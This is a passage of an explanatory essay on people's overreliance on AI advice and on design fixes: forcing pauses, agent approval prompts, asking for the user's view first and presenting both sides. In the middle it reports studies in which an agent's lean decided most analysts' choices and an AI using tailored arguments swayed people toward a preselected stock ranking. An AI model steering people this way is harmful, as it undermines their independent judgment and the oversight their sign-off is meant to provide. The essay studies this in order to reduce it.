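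The topics are a bigger problem. The only true text that anyone saw plain was about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha, and different people rated them. Suppose readers can spot fabrication and rate a true text 1.5 points higher than a false one on the same subject, but also rate anything about quantum computing 2 points lower because it sounds far-fetched. The gap would then be 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is what the researchers found. Separating the two effects would require showing people a true and a false version of every topic, and the researchers acknowledge that their design didn't fully do this.

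The same mixing of topics affects the other rows, although it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points. It also makes the banner hard to assess. People rated true texts higher with the banner than without it, the reverse of the result for the headlines, but the texts were on different subjects.

### Making people stop and think

Warnings, labels and panels give people more to read, while an older approach changes when they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this before chat assistants were common, using a simulated AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for it, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Unlike the health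 cards, they changed what people chose. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them.

Later research summarised by Zhou and colleagues found that AI systems can also reduce overreliance by highlighting uncertain wording or by withholding a direct answer, a milder way of making people do some of the work themselves. The results vary between tasks and users.

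Pauses are manageable for a single decision but add up with an agent. If an agent took 40 actions to finish a task, a 30-second wait before each would add 20 minutes. People may also stop paying attention to a check they see constantly. Claude Code used to ask users to approve its actions, and they approved 93% of the requests, according to a newsletter by mvidmar (2026) in *The AI Architect*. Anthropic dropped the step by default in August 2026.

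mvidmar thinks people were approving out of habit, which is plausible, but the 93% doesn't prove it. Imagine 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful user might refuse all ten, plus 60 harmless ones to be on the safe side. A careless user might refuse 70 at random and would on average stop less than one of the harmful ones. Both would approve 93%. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know how often people approved the harmful requests.

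Designers could also prompt scrutiny only when it is likely to help. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes a system that decides whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold its answer. Its designers can train it to make people's immediate decisions more accurate or to help them learn over time. These aims can conflict because people who aren't shown an answer to copy may learn more but make more mistakes along the way.

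### Asking for the user's view first

According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggested after their trial with analysts that agents could ask for the user's own assessment before giving a view, or present the best argument for each option. The trial didn't test either change, but its results offer some clues about the first.

The agent's lean had an effect of about 53 percentage points on analysts who had already stated a view, compared with 72 points overall. If asking people for their view first reduced the effect to 53 points for everyone, they would follow the agent about 77% of the time (50% + 53 ÷ 2) instead of 86%, and the agent would still settle most of the decisions. This estimate may be optimistic, because the analysts who volunteered an opinion were probably surer of it than people who give one only because an agent asks.

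An experiment on investment advice also suggests that deciding before consulting an AI offers limited protection against its influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, gave 240 people an argument for and against each of three pharmaceutical stocks and asked them to rank the stocks. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI that argued for a preselected order, which either matched theirs or differed from it, and ranked the stocks again. The share who reconsidered their ranking was 35.0% when the AI's arguments were not tailored and 59.2% when it tailored them to the person's circumstances and values. With tailored arguments, people also moved closer to the AI's order.

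All the participants had decided first and read both sides, so the experiment can't show how much either step helped, but it does show that many people can still be swayed after both. Those who heard tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, while their trust in the AI didn't detectably change. Being aware of the influence didn't stop it from working. Some may have been glad to hear how the stocks related to their own situation, and the researchers had chosen a task with no single correct ranking, so changing one's mind wasn't a mistake.

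Deciding first can also help people who later change their minds, if they write the decision down. Bem and McConnell's participants misremembered what they had thought a week earlier, and a written note would have corrected them. KIberblick advises people to note which way they are leaning before they write a prompt, and to record which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones they examined themselves. An analyst who had written "yield per dollar" at nine and reported yield per hectare at ten could see that the measure had changed. A note also captures opinions that the user never mentioned to the assistant, which CoTrace's record of who introduced each requirement does not.

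Asking people for their view first works less well when they don't have one, as was probably true of many Greenfields analysts. If the agent required an answer, an analyst might give an arbitrary one and then feel obliged to defend it. That may still be better for a board that commissions several reports, because the arbitrary choices of different people tend to vary more than the choices of teams that follow the same agent.

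### Arguing both sides

Someone without an opinion may get more from hearing the best case for each option. A good argument for each side would have shown the Greenfields analysts that there was a serious alternative. They mostly heard one side, so they could finish the task without realising this.

People may accept a list of options without a recommendation more readily than a forced pause. A study by Wiesenfeld and Nov, which wkiri summarises in *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, asked people what kind of advice they wanted on health and finance. They preferred options with a recommendation from a human expert, but options alone from an AI. However, people don't always use what they say they want, and someone in a hurry may ask the assistant to pick one.

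An assistant that argues both sides can still lean toward one. It chooses which case to put first and how much effort to put into each, and a weak argument for the other option could make its preferred option look better than no argument would. A researcher could test for this by assigning the lean at random, as in the original trial, and telling the assistant to present both cases. If the lean effect stayed near 72 points, adding the second argument would have made little difference.

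When a question has one right answer, giving both sides equal weight can also lead people to reject it. To try to avoid this, *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses an algorithm to choose which analyses of an AI's recommendation people see. A language model writes the analyses, some supporting the recommendation and others opposing it. In tasks that asked people to predict incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, the algorithm chose supporting analyses significantly more often when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong. A designer would want this result, but the system still controls which evidence people see.

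Such an algorithm has no single right answer to aim for in the Greenfields task, because neither measure of productivity is wrong. The agent could instead run the analysis with both measures and report the two estimates alongside the two arguments. The analyst would then see that one measure puts the benefit above the board's threshold and the other puts it below, and would know that the choice was worth raising with the board.

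Scrutiny takes time, and the Greenfields analysts spent only about an hour on the whole report. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues want organisations to settle in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them. Otherwise, a signature on a recommendation becomes weaker evidence that the signer reached an independent view.
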